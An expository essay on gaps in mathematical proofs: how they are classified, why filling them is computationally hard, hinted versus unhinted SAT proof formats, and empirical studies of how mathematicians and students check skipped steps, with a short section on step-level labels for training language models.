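# Skipped steps in mathematical proofs and the cost of checking them

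## What a skipped step is and what it asks of a checker

A mathematical proof is a sequence of statements in which each one follows from those before it. Written proofs rarely contain the whole sequence. Authors leave out inferences they consider obvious, often marking the gap with a word such as "clearly" or "similarly". The checker, whether a referee, a student, a paid grader or a computer program, then has to decide how to handle the missing part.

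The sentences "clearly n² + n is even for every whole number n" and "clearly n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n" look alike, and neither comes with a reason. A reader can supply one for the first in a few seconds. n² + n equals n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers, and one of them is always even, so the product is even.

The claim about primes also survives a first inspection. Setting n to 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime, and the table in Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, shows only primes up to n = 39, where the value is 1601. The claim fails at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². Spot checks could easily miss this. Only 14 of the 101 values of n from 0 to 100 give a number that is not prime, so a checker who tried five of them at random would see only primes nearly half the time.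 Readers who know more algebra can refute the claim without the table. Harvey Mudd College's *Formula for Primes?* gives the general fact that no non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients yields a prime at every natural number, and in this case it is enough to put n = 41, which makes all three terms multiples of 41. But these readers, too, have to supply an argument that is not on the page. A checker cannot tell the two sentences apart by their wording and has to rebuild each step, which means supplying the missing argument, or finding that there is none, in order to judge the step.

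### What counts as a gap

A gap is a place in a written proof where the text does not by itself show that the next claim follows. Often the missing piece is a lemma, a smaller statement that an author proves or cites on the way to the main one. For example, the claim that n² + n is even relies on the unstated lemma that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Formal proofs seem to offer a way to define gaps without mentioning a reader. A formal proof is a list of formulas in an artificial language. Each formula is either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier formulas, so a program can check the proof. According to Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, it is almost an orthodoxy that an ordinary proof is rigorous when mathematicians could translate it into a formal one. He thinks this view probably owes its standing to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French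 mathematicians who published under one name.

In an earlier article, *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (2014), Hamami tried three ways of turning this view into a definition of a gap. If a gap is any place where nobody has written out the formal derivation, then nearly every step in nearly every journal article is a gap. If it is a place where no formal derivation exists, then a one-line "proof" that jumps from the axioms to the prime number theorem, a deep result about how the primes thin out, has no gap, because a formal proof of that theorem exists. The third definition counts a step as a gap when nobody could *routinely* produce the derivation. Hamami does not reject this version, but he finds it too vague to use, because the people who write formal proofs for computers hardly ever find the work routine. It seems hard to define a gap without referring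 to what readers can be expected to know.

### Fallis's classification

The philosopher Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, classified gaps by what the proof's author had done. An author leaves an inferential gap when the argument they have in mind is faulty. Seoane (2025), in *Lagunas expresivas en la demostración euclidiana*, recounts Fallis's example, an article by the mathematician Kershner in which the reasoning failed and the proposition turned out not to be provable. Someone who asserted that n² + n + 41 is always prime because it gives forty primes in a row would leave the same kind of gap. In milder cases, the proposition can be proved, but not by the argument the author had in mind.

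An enthymematic gap occurs when an author has a sound argument in mind but does not write all of it down. The name comes from the enthymeme, an argument with an unstated part. Kurt Gödel left a large gap of this kind when he published only a sketch of a proof for his second incompleteness theorem, that certain formal systems cannot prove their own consistency. Many mathematicians have since worked through the details, and the argument holds.

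A proof has an untraversed gap when its author has not tried to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by a basic inference. The famous example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. The proof relies on a computer for a large number of cases that its human readers did not work through. Fallis called a gap universally untraversed when the author also has no reason to think that anyone else has gone through the whole chain of inferences. An author who writes "the other eleven cases are similar" leaves such a gap if they have tried none of those cases and know of nobody who has. Fallis thought this was fairly common, since mathematicians see little to gain from checking tedious details that they are sure would work out. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, points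 to later interviews with mathematicians that bear out his view that gaps of this kind are mostly innocent.

These categories can overlap. Kershner's article had both an enthymematic gap and an inferential one, and an author can go through every step carefully and still misjudge one of them. The classification is hard for a checker to apply because it describes what the author thought, wrote and worked through, and the checker usually has only the page. A claim introduced by "clearly" could involve any kind of gap on Fallis's list. Seoane similarly objects that the scheme leaves out the audience and the context in which an author skips a step. Hamami's version partly answers this objection, because he counts a gap as enthymematic only if people who share the relevant background could easily reconstruct what is missing.

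### Three questions about a step

A checker usually cannot tell what the author was thinking, so it is more useful to ask whether the claim is true, whether it follows from what came before, and whether the text has shown that it follows. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, as variations on the opening examples show.

| Step as written | Is it true? | Does it follow? | Has the text shown it? |
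|---|---|---|---|
| "n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is even, so n² + n is even" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Clearly n² + n is even" | Yes | Yes | No, the reader has to supply the lemma |
| "n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0 to 39, so it is prime for n = 42" | Yes, the value is 1847 | No | No |
| "Clearly n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" | No | No | No |

Here, "follow" means to follow by the route the text indicates. Otherwise, every theorem would follow from the axioms in one line, as in Hamami's example.

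A critic can attack a proof by showing that its conclusion is false or that its argument does not support the conclusion. *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* calls the first rebutting and the second undercutting, terms it borrows from the theory of argument. Undercutting a proof leaves open whether its conclusion is true, but rebutting the conclusion also undercuts the proof, because a correct proof cannot have a false conclusion. In the empirical sciences, by contrast, two sound studies can support opposite conclusions.

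The hardest of these questions to pin down is whether the text has shown that a claim follows. One standard is transferability. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro, 2023) defines a transferable proof as one from which a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem, using only prior knowledge and what the proof contains. By this standard, "clearly n² + n is even" passes among mathematicians but may fail in a classroom where the pupils have only just met algebra. A step is under-justified when its claim may be true but its written support falls short of the standard being applied, so two checkers with different standards can disagree about a step without either being wrong.

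### Why authors leave gaps

Most gaps are deliberate. Journals press authors to save space, and spelling out every inference would obscure a proof's main idea with material its readers already know. Some of what a proof conveys may never be written down. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) examines a proof from a lecture and finds that nobody had stated its key strategy in full. The paper offers no fixed rule for how much implicit material a writer should spell out.

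Some of the missing cases in Euclid's *Elements* follow from the written proof by relabelling, while others need an argument of their own. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, Euclid supposes that one of the sides is longer and derives an absurdity. He never mentions the case where the other side is longer. Seoane observes that no trained reader takes this for a blunder, because swapping the letters turns the written case into the missing one. Elsewhere Euclid proves that when two straight lines cross inside a circle, the lengths of the two pieces of one line have the same product as those of the other. He treats the cases where both lines pass through the centre and where neither does, but omits the case where only one does, which relabelling cannot produce. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a team that rewrote Euclid's proofs for a computer to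 check had to add this case. The team marked 17 gaps of this sort in the third book of the *Elements*, and conceded that what counts as one is subjective. A reader finds out which kind of gap a missing case is by trying to write it.

Whether a step is obvious therefore depends partly on the reader. For about two thousand years, students of Euclid accepted inferences that they read off the diagram, many of which mathematicians now regard as gaps. Hamami calls these rigorization gaps and adds them to Fallis's list, since Euclid had neither made a mistake by the standards of his time nor knowingly left anything out.

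### What a checker can do at a gap

A checker who reaches a gap can rebuild the missing argument, trust the author, object, or look for a counterexample. Rebuilding settles the most, because a checker who succeeds knows that the claim follows and can explain why. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the argument may not exist or the checker may not have found it. Trusting the author takes almost no effort, but a checker who does so will approve both of the opening sentences. Approving the one about primes would be a false acceptance, which is the approval of a step that is wrong or under-justified by the standard in force.

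Looking for a counterexample works well when a claim is false and fails early. The claim that n² + n + 4 is always prime fails at the first value, n = 0, but a checker who starts from zero has to get through forty primes before n² + n + 41 fails. The search also can't expose a step that is true but unsupported, because a true claim has no counterexample.

A checker who objects to a skipped step hands the work of filling it back to the author. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) observes that a proof may count as refuted if neither its reader nor its author can bridge a gap, but that large gaps sometimes make good proofs appear refuted. Something like this happened to Kurt Heegner, who in 1952 published a proof about a family of number systems called complex quadratic fields. Aberdein recounts that other mathematicians presumed the proof had inherited a gap from earlier work and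 proved the result again by other means. One of them later reread Heegner's proof and concluded that its gap was "very minor".

An objection can also end in deadlock. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto posted 500 pages containing a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. Several mathematicians independently reported a gap at the same place, Corollary 3.12. Two of them, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, went to Kyoto in March 2018 to discuss it with him. They had tried to rebuild the argument in a simplified form and found the result inconsistent. Mochizuki agreed that the simplified theory was absurd but denied that it was his. The papers appeared in 2021 with the disputed proof broadly unchanged, and Scholze wrote in a review that it was still not a proof. Aberdein's account suggests that the checker and the author may disagree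 about whether a rebuilt argument is the one the author meant, a difficulty that is not apparent in the small examples. Referees must choose among these options with every submission, and Greiffenhagen, who has studied how they work, finds it surprisingly difficult to check whether an argument is a proof.

### Step labels and process supervision

The same choice now arises in training language models, which write out solutions to mathematical problems one step at a time. A developer can train on whether the final answer is right, which is called outcome supervision, or on a verdict for each step, called a step label, which is process supervision. Process supervision is appealing partly because outcome supervision rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues asked human labelers to mark steps as positive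 (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous), and supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step. They gathered 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a reward model, a second model that estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates into a score for the whole solution. When this model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time, more often than a reward model trained on final answers did. Because human labels are expensive, developers also produce labels automatically. One method, Math-Shepherd, described in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), judges a step by whether a model that continues from it can reach the correct answer, so a true claim with no support could do well.

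A step label combines the answers to the three questions into one verdict, and the labelling rule determines how much a gap counts. Under the rule in *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step is one that a checker can verify from common knowledge, simple calculation or a quick reference. The checker marks a step bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if the claim is true. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is more lenient. Graders accept omitted routine algebra, and flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. An omitted calculation that is long but standard could therefore fail under the VersaPRM rule and pass under the other. A checker who follows VersaPRM can stop once the effort becomes large, whereas a grader under the lenient policy has to judge whether a competent reader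 could fill the gap, and often the surest way to do that is to try filling it.

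## Why a missing argument turns checking into search

A checker who follows a complete argument compares each line with the lines before it. If a step is missing, the checker has to search for lines that would fill the gap, and these may not exist. Logic and complexity theory describe fairly exactly how much the two tasks differ in difficulty.

### Checking a complete proof

In a formal proof, every line that is not an axiom follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule such as modus ponens, which gives B from the two lines A and "if A then B". When a line's sources are listed, a program only has to look them up and compare symbols. Without that list, the program can try every pair of earlier lines. For the last line of a 1,000-line proof, there are about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment, and doubling the length of the proof only quadruples the number.

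Complexity theorists regard a task as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, studied proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and their general notion of a proof system has become standard. According to *Complexity of Propositional Proofs*, such a system must have a proof of every tautology (a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its parts) and of nothing else, and valid proofs must be easy to verify by computation. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, considers fast checking the one basic property that every formal notion of proof must have. Checking time is polynomial in the length of the proof, so a very long proof can still take a very long time to check.

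### Searching for a missing argument

Suppose a text states A and then claims C, with nothing in between. To rebuild the step, the checker has to find out whether a derivation of C from A exists. The difficulty depends on whether the derivation has a length limit.

With a limit, the question is whether there is a derivation of at most k symbols. A checker can verify a proposed derivation in polynomial time, so the question belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be verified that quickly. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that the question is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, so a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (that P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, is smaller than NP), but nobody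 has proved it. Buss's theorem concerns formulas with no premise A. Deciding whether a short derivation fills a gap is at least as hard in general, because a claim with no premises is one kind of gap.

Gödel raised the same question in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, reproduced in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021). He asked how quickly the running time of the best possible machine must grow with the length n of the proof it is looking for. He thought it quite possible that the time grows only in proportion to n or n², in which case a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Buss points out that this would mean P equals NP. The proven lower bound, that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, does not rule this out. Buss expects faster growth based on experience, because mathematics has been hard for both people and machines,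 and some of that difficulty can be expressed as a question about proofs of moderate length.

The NP-completeness result assumes that the input gives k in unary, as a row of k marks. In decimal notation, a k of one million takes only seven digits, but a proof of that length would take far longer to write out than the question takes to read. Unary suits human checking well enough, since the missing argument should be short enough for someone to write down. The result also assumes that k limits the number of symbols in the proof. Buss (1991), in *The undecidability of k-provability*, showed that if k limits the number of lines instead, the problem is undecidable for the sequent calculus, a standard formal system for first-order logic. Under that limit, each line can still be any length.

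First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is" to the propositional connectives. If a missing argument in this logic can be any length, the search for it is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether such an argument exists. A program can list all derivations in order of length and will eventually reach one that fills the gap, if there is one. If there is none, the program may run forever without ever establishing that. Pudlak notes that for the same reason no computable function of a formula limits the size of its proof. In propositional logic, a table of all combinations of truth values always settles whether C follows from A, but with 30 basic statements the table has more than a billion rows.

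### Counting the possible fillings

The search grows quickly with the number of missing moves. Suppose a reader sees 20 plausible moves at each point in an argument, such as factoring an expression, splitting into cases or applying a known theorem, and the author has left out four moves in a row. The reader then has 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences to consider, which would take about 44 hours at one sequence per second.

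If the author states a lemma at the midpoint, the reader has two gaps of two moves each, and the number falls to 2 × 20² = 800, or about 13 minutes. Stating all three intermediate claims reduces it to 4 × 20 = 80. The lemma helps so much because the reader can fill in each half separately, without combining every possible first half with every possible second half.

Experts see fewer plausible moves at each point. In the example of n² + n from the previous section, a beginner might try several values of n or draw a picture, while a practised reader factors the expression at once. A reader who sees five plausible moves at each point has 5⁴ = 625 sequences to try without the midpoint lemma and 50 with it. Experts also know results that combine several moves into one. If one of these covers two of the four missing moves, the argument shortens to three moves and the expert has 5³ = 125 sequences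 to try. So the same gap can be trivial for an expert and practically impossible for a student to fill, even though both understand every statement on the page.

The model is simplified in that it treats all moves as equally promising and assumes that the reader can't tell when they are getting close. Some readers also work backwards from the claim. If both directions offer 20 moves, then after two moves each way they can look for a match between two lists of 400 results, without the author's help. The model still shows why failure is hard to interpret. A reader who has tried all 160,000 sequences knows only that no four-move argument built from those moves works. Allowing a fifth move would raise the number of sequences to 3.2 million.

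### Removing lemmas altogether

Lemmas also let an author prove something once and use it many times. In a chain of ten lemmas, the proof of each might use the one before it twice. An author who wrote out the argument at each use, instead of stating lemmas, would have to write the proof of the first lemma 512 times.

Logicians have studied a more drastic version of this. In Gentzen's sequent calculus, the "cut" rule lets a proof establish an intermediate statement, or lemma, and then use it to reach a conclusion in which the lemma no longer appears. Gentzen showed in 1935 that anything provable with cuts is also provable without them. But removing the cuts can make a proof vastly longer, and Pudlak explains that no fixed number of repeated exponentials limits the growth. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov published the classic examples in 1979, families of theorems whose proofs with lemmas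 stay fairly short while the shortest proofs without them grow like a tower of powers of two. The tower runs 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits.

Leaving out a one-line lemma may therefore add far more than a line to the checker's work. A checker who cannot think of the lemma may still be able to prove the claim without it, but that proof could be too long for anyone to write down. It is unclear how often this happens in real mathematics. Pudlak says that researchers can prove lower bounds on the length of proofs only for artificial statements or for natural statements in very weak systems, so nobody can yet show that a given theorem from an ordinary journal depends on its lemmas to this degree.

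### Attempts to define "obvious"

Gaps would cause little trouble if authors skipped only obvious steps and "obvious" had an exact definition that a program could test. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1987), discussing attempts to write down common sense in logical form, attributes to Patrick Hayes the proposal that whatever is obvious to people must have a short proof. McDermott objects that this makes sense only if a good part of people's reasoning is deductive.

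The proposal also has a problem within mathematics. Ten pigeons obviously can't each have their own hole if there are only nine holes. Logicians write this principle as a propositional formula for each number of holes. According to Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, these formulas became the prime example of tautologies that are hard to prove in weaker systems. In resolution, a simple system that many automated provers have used, the proofs grow exponentially with the number of holes. Whether an obvious fact has a short proof therefore depends on the rules available. Even a short proof may be hard to find, as the 160,000 sequences show.

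In 1981 the logician Martin Davis proposed that, roughly, an inference is obvious if someone can justify it by applying each general premise to at most one set of particular objects. For example, getting from a < b and b < c to a < c takes one application of the premise that if x < y and y < z, then x < z, so the inference is obvious. Adding c < d and concluding a < d takes two applications, so that inference is not obvious under the definition, even though anyone who knows what "<" means would accept it immediately. The advantage of the definition is that a program's search for a justification must end, because there are only finitely many ways to match single copies of the premises.

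Piotr Rudnicki took up the problem in 1987 with proof-checking programs for teaching in mind. He defined a class of inferences in first-order logic, proposed that these are the obvious ones, and obtained a procedure for recognising them directly from the definition. He was working on Mizar, a proof assistant whose language resembles ordinary mathematical writing and whose designers wanted a fast checker of limited power. According to *Mizar Proof Structure*, the inferences the checker accepts should be neither too strong nor too simple for people to understand, and an author has to break up any inference too complicated for it. Mizar's developers could also replace the checker. *Computer aided reasoning* compares two proofs of the same proposition that use the same idea but are written for different checkers, the stronger of which uses Davis's definition.

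A step that passes such a test may still be opaque to a reader. Urban (2008), in *Explaining Mizar atomic inferences*, describes a step that Mizar handles as a single inference but that he found "quite subtle" and understood only after an automated theorem prover had produced an explanation. Developers have also kept adding to what Mizar can accept without explanation. Naumowicz (2015), in *Automating Boolean Set Operations in Mizar Proof Checking*, connected it to an outside solver so that more steps would count as obvious. These definitions of obviousness are exact, and an author can use them to decide when to add a line. But they describe what one program can fill in and match human judgement only loosely, so a referee could not use them to decide what an author may leave out.

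### Proofs with and without hints

In computer science, researchers can measure how much extra work it takes to check a proof that leaves out reasons. One example is the proofs printed by satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a list of conditions, called clauses, can all hold at once. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware and software designs. If the clauses are compatible, the solver prints values that satisfy them, which anyone can test. If they are not, it prints a proof, a sequence of further clauses that ends in a contradiction. Each clause in the sequence normally follows from earlier ones.

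The most widely used format for these proofs, DRAT, lists the new clauses without saying where they come from. A newer format, LRAT, adds hints: after each clause come the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order of use. Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, shows both formats for a tiny problem with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

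The first new clause in both proofs is "x", and the LRAT line adds the hint "1 2". To check it, a program assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, clause 2 forces y to be false, and the contradiction shows that x must be true. A program reading the DRAT version makes the same deductions but first has to find the clauses that force them. This is easy with four clauses. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) explains that in realistic problems a single step may require thousands of forced deductions, and that finding the next clause to use is the slowest part of checking. With hints, the checking time is proportional to the length of the hints, according to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026).

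Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021), in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, report that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the original problem, while the time for checking an LRAT proof is negligible by comparison. They also tried a compromise called FRAT, which makes hints optional. They changed a solver to write hints for its most common kinds of step, covering about a third of the places in its code that produce new clauses. On 96 problems, filling in the remaining reasons took 382 seconds in total, against 1,700 seconds for DRAT. When they deleted the hints from the same proofs, the time advantage disappeared, even though they had since improved their gap-filling program. This is good evidence that the hints produced the saving.

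Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, went further and made a solver write hints for every step. They tested it on unsatisfiable problems from a 2022 competition. Compared with solving alone, producing and checking a proof added an average of 180% to the time with DRAT, 125% with FRAT and 30% with LRAT. Writing the LRAT hints slowed the solver by only about 5%. In one extreme case, converting a 400-megabyte FRAT proof into a 3.8-gigabyte LRAT proof took nearly ten hours, although problems of that family had taken less than ten minutes to solve. They could not explain this and reported it as a possible fault in the conversion program, so the delay may have little to do with gaps.

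Producing the hints takes the solver little work because it has just derived the clause and still has the reasons available. Similarly, an author who leaves an enthymematic gap has already worked out the argument that the checker would have to find again. An author who leaves an untraversed gap has not worked out the argument, so filling the gap would take more than copying it down.

These measurements probably understate the difficulty of gaps in ordinary mathematics. A mechanical procedure can always recover the reason missing from a DRAT step, and it can do so in polynomial time without choosing between promising ideas or inventing a lemma. Yet leaving out even this routine information can make checking a proof slower than solving the problem.

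### Errors in steps that nobody rebuilds

Because rebuilding skipped steps takes a lot of work, a checker may rebuild some and trust the rest. As an invented example, suppose a proof skips 40 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of being false, and the checker rebuilds a quarter of them and catches any error there. If errors occur independently, the chance that the other 30 steps are all right is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one undetected error is about 14%. Rebuilding half of the steps would lower it to about 10%, and rebuilding none would raise it to about 18%.

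Independence is a strong assumption, because an author who misunderstands a definition may get several steps wrong for the same reason. If errors cluster in this way and the average error rate is unchanged, a proof is less likely to contain any error. A proof that does contain errors tends to have several, so a random sample of its steps is more likely to expose one. Even without independence, the chance of an undetected error is at most 30 × 0.5% = 15%, as long as the error rate in the unchecked steps stays the same.

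The chance of missing an error also depends heavily on which steps the checker picks. Suppose that ten of the 40 steps are risky, with a 1.7% chance of error each, and the other 30 are safe, with a 0.1% chance each. The average is still 0.5%. Rebuilding the ten risky steps leaves about a 3% chance of an undetected error, while rebuilding ten safe ones, perhaps because they are easier, leaves about 17%. A checker with a good sense of where proofs go wrong can therefore remove most of the risk by rebuilding a few steps, but the calculation does not show whether real checkers have that sense.

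Random sampling works much better for some proofs. Pudlak describes the PCP theorem, a 1992 result under which a verifier can judge with high probability whether a proof is correct by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. But the proof has to be written in a special encoding that spreads the effect of any error over the whole text. In an ordinary proof, one step can be false while the other 39 look sound.

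### How much ability a gap demands

The complexity results don't measure how much work it takes to fill a typical gap. NP-completeness and undecidability describe the hardest cases, and a problem with either property can have many easy instances. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet Baek and colleagues note that modern solvers can often handle problems with millions of variables and clauses. Authors also choose which steps to skip, usually with a reader in mind, so the gaps in published proofs are far from a random or worst-case selection. Only observing people at work can show how long they take to fill in skipped steps and how often they succeed.

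To rebuild a proof, a checker needs the ability to produce each missing piece, which can be far less than the ability to prove the theorem. Suppose the proof with 40 gaps lacks four moves at each, and a reader again sees 20 plausible moves at every point. Filling all the gaps means trying at most 40 × 160,000 = 6.4 million sequences. Finding the same 160 moves with no written proof would mean searching among 20¹⁶⁰ sequences, a number with 209 digits. The written claims therefore remove nearly all of the difficulty. Checking requires the ability to prove the theorem only when the gap is as large as the theorem, as in the one-line "proof" of the prime number theorem.

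One party can find the missing argument and another can check it. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues let a fast but untrusted program fill in the reasons missing from a DRAT proof, then have a simpler, formally verified program check the result. The verified program can confirm the reasons but could not have found them efficiently. A referee who asks the author for details divides the work in the same way. A successful check may therefore establish the theorem without showing that the proof was correct as written. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that the untrusted program might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one.

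Rejecting a step can be harder to justify than accepting it. A checker who accepts a step after rebuilding it can show the missing argument to anyone who doubts it. If the claim does not follow, the checker can show a counterexample instead, such as n = 40 for the claim about primes. But some claims follow only by an argument too long to find or write down, and for these the checker may have nothing to show. Cook and Reckhow proved, in a theorem that Pudlak presents, that some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems in which the answer "no" is easy to confirm. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal. If they are right, every proof system has true claims with neither a short proof nor a counterexample. A checker who gets stuck at such a step can truthfully report that the text has not shown it, but often cannot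 tell whether a more capable checker would have found a short argument.

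## Experiments on how mathematicians and students read skipped steps

Researchers in mathematics education study what people do at a skipped step by giving them short arguments and asking whether each one is a valid proof. Some researchers ask the readers to think aloud, and others record where they look. The interview studies involved only eight to thirteen people each, so they are better evidence of what readers sometimes do than of how often readers in general do it.

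### Inferring the missing rule

Each step in a proof relies on a rule, which authors often leave unstated. Suppose a proof says that the terms of a sequence keep increasing and concludes that they grow without limit. This step assumes that every increasing sequence grows without limit, which is false because 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on increase forever but never reach 1. A reader has to infer the rule before they can refute it. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, call such a rule a warrant and divide the reader's job into noticing that a step needs one, inferring which one the author had in mind, and judging whether it is valid.

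In 2005 Lara Alcock and Keith Weber asked thirteen undergraduate mathematics majors to judge a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports that six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting verdicts alone would therefore overstate the students' success.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, used simpler material. They interviewed eight undergraduates a few weeks into an introductory proof course. Each student judged four arguments, written by earlier students and meant to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One argument is correct, one is full of errors, and one proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². The fourth leaves a gap when it rewrites n² = 3x as n × n = 3x and immediately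 concludes that 3 divides n.

The students' first verdicts were right in 15 of 32 cases, which Selden and Selden compare to guessing. The comparison is a little harsh, because nine of the other 17 answers were "unsure", and 65% of the 23 definite verdicts were right. After reading all four arguments again, the students got 26 of 32 right. But by then the interviewer, who also taught the course, had asked them probing questions and answered theirs, and no longer accepted "unsure" for the final verdicts. The improvement suggests that students can learn to check proofs, but it does not show how well they would do alone.

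Most of the errors the students found were in notation and calculation. They had more trouble with the structure of an argument, and only two of them judged the converse argument correctly at first. They also relied heavily on whether they felt they understood an argument. One student correctly rejected the argument with the gap, writing that it was not a proof and that she did not understand its reasoning. She then wrongly accepted the converse argument because it was the easiest for her to understand.

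### How mathematicians fill in a step

Weber gave the same four arguments to eight mathematics professors at a regional university in the southern United States and said that students had written them. All were active in research, though none specialised in number theory. They thought aloud as they read. The table compares their verdicts with those of Selden and Selden's students.

| Argument | Students judging correctly at first | Students judging correctly at the end | Mathematicians' verdicts |
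|---|---|---|---|
| Full of errors | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 invalid |
| Correct proof | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 valid, 1 invalid |
| Gap before the conclusion | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 valid, 5 invalid, 1 undecided |
| Proof of the converse | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 invalid |

The mathematician who rejected the correct proof objected to its awkward first three lines. Only the argument with the gap divided them seriously.

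Weber then showed the participants up to four harder arguments, presented as a mathematician's submissions to an expository journal. Across both sets, he counted 225 cases in which a participant read a claim that they could reasonably judge. Participants accepted the claim at once and without comment in 122 cases, rejected it in 20, and could not decide in six. In the other 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept it.

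The participants constructed something close to a proof of the missing step in only 15 of those 77 cases. One such step was the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 cannot be a perfect square. Such a number is odd, so one participant multiplied out (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1 and saw that an odd square always leaves remainder 1. In another 33 cases, the participants gave an informal reason and left out the details. For example, one participant read the claim that if a product of two numbers leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, then one factor leaves remainder 1 and the other leaves remainder 3. He asked himself how else two remainders could multiply to give 3, and moved on without working through the possible products.

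The participants relied on examples in 19 cases. In seven of these, working through an example showed them why the claim held in general. In the other 12, they had noticed a pattern, failed to find a counterexample or, in two cases, tried a single value. One participant accepted the claim about perfect squares after squaring 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24. Another tested seven numbers before accepting that every positive whole number is a power of two times an odd number. Both claims are true, but someone testing this way would also have accepted the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

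Weber suggests two explanations for this reliance on examples. The mathematicians may have seen how to turn their examples into a deductive argument without bothering to do it, or they may have settled for a high degree of confidence and read on. He did not ask them how certain they were, so he could not tell from his data which explanation was right. Examples are also unusually convenient in number theory, and one participant said he would not ordinarily use them.

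Despite these habits, all eight mathematicians rejected one of the harder arguments, which Weber had written himself as a foil. Its conclusion, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, is true. But the argument relies on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1, which fails at 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The error was easy to find, since anyone who tests small numbers soon reaches 9. Nobody in the study spent more than twenty minutes on a proof, and Weber points out that validating a proof in real research may take weeks.

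### Where readers look

Thinking aloud may change how people read. Inglis and Alcock note that talking can take attention away from the proof, but can also help, because readers who explain a text to themselves tend to understand it better. People may also leave out important parts of what they did or report things that did not happen. For these reasons, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research-active mathematicians as they judged short arguments.

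The students spent a larger share of their time on what Inglis and Alcock call surface features, such as algebraic notation. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that the mathematicians were working harder to infer unstated warrants. This is plausible, because a reader has to compare two lines to work out how one leads to the next. But we can't tell from these eye movements whether the reader found a warrant, or whether it was valid.

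It also doesn't show whether the warrant was the author's or the reader's. Inglis and Alcock observe that the mathematicians Weber studied sometimes filled a gap with a reason clearly different from the one the author had intended. This does little harm if the reader accepts the step, because any sound reason shows that the claim is true. But a reader who rejects a step because its warrant is invalid needs to have identified the author's warrant. Otherwise, the reader may be refuting an argument the author didn't make.

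Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before reading it closely. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) describe both reading line by line and dividing a proof into larger blocks to check whether together they yield the theorem. Several professors in Weber's earlier study said they began with an overview. One said he reads through a proof "to get the big picture" and then goes back for the details. Inglis and Alcock reply that none of these professors did this while Weber was observing them, and the eye recordings did not support the mathematicians' accounts either.

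The mathematicians may have been describing how they read long papers, whereas a five-line argument leaves little to skim. Weber did find that seven of his eight participants identified the type of proof, such as a proof by contradiction, before they checked individual lines. One read that a number was odd and looked ahead to make sure the author had also dealt with even numbers. A reader can learn a good deal about a proof's structure from a quick look like this, without skimming the whole text. The dispute matters for skipped steps because someone who judges a long proof by its blocks could approve it without examining the gaps inside each block.

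### What mathematicians disagree about

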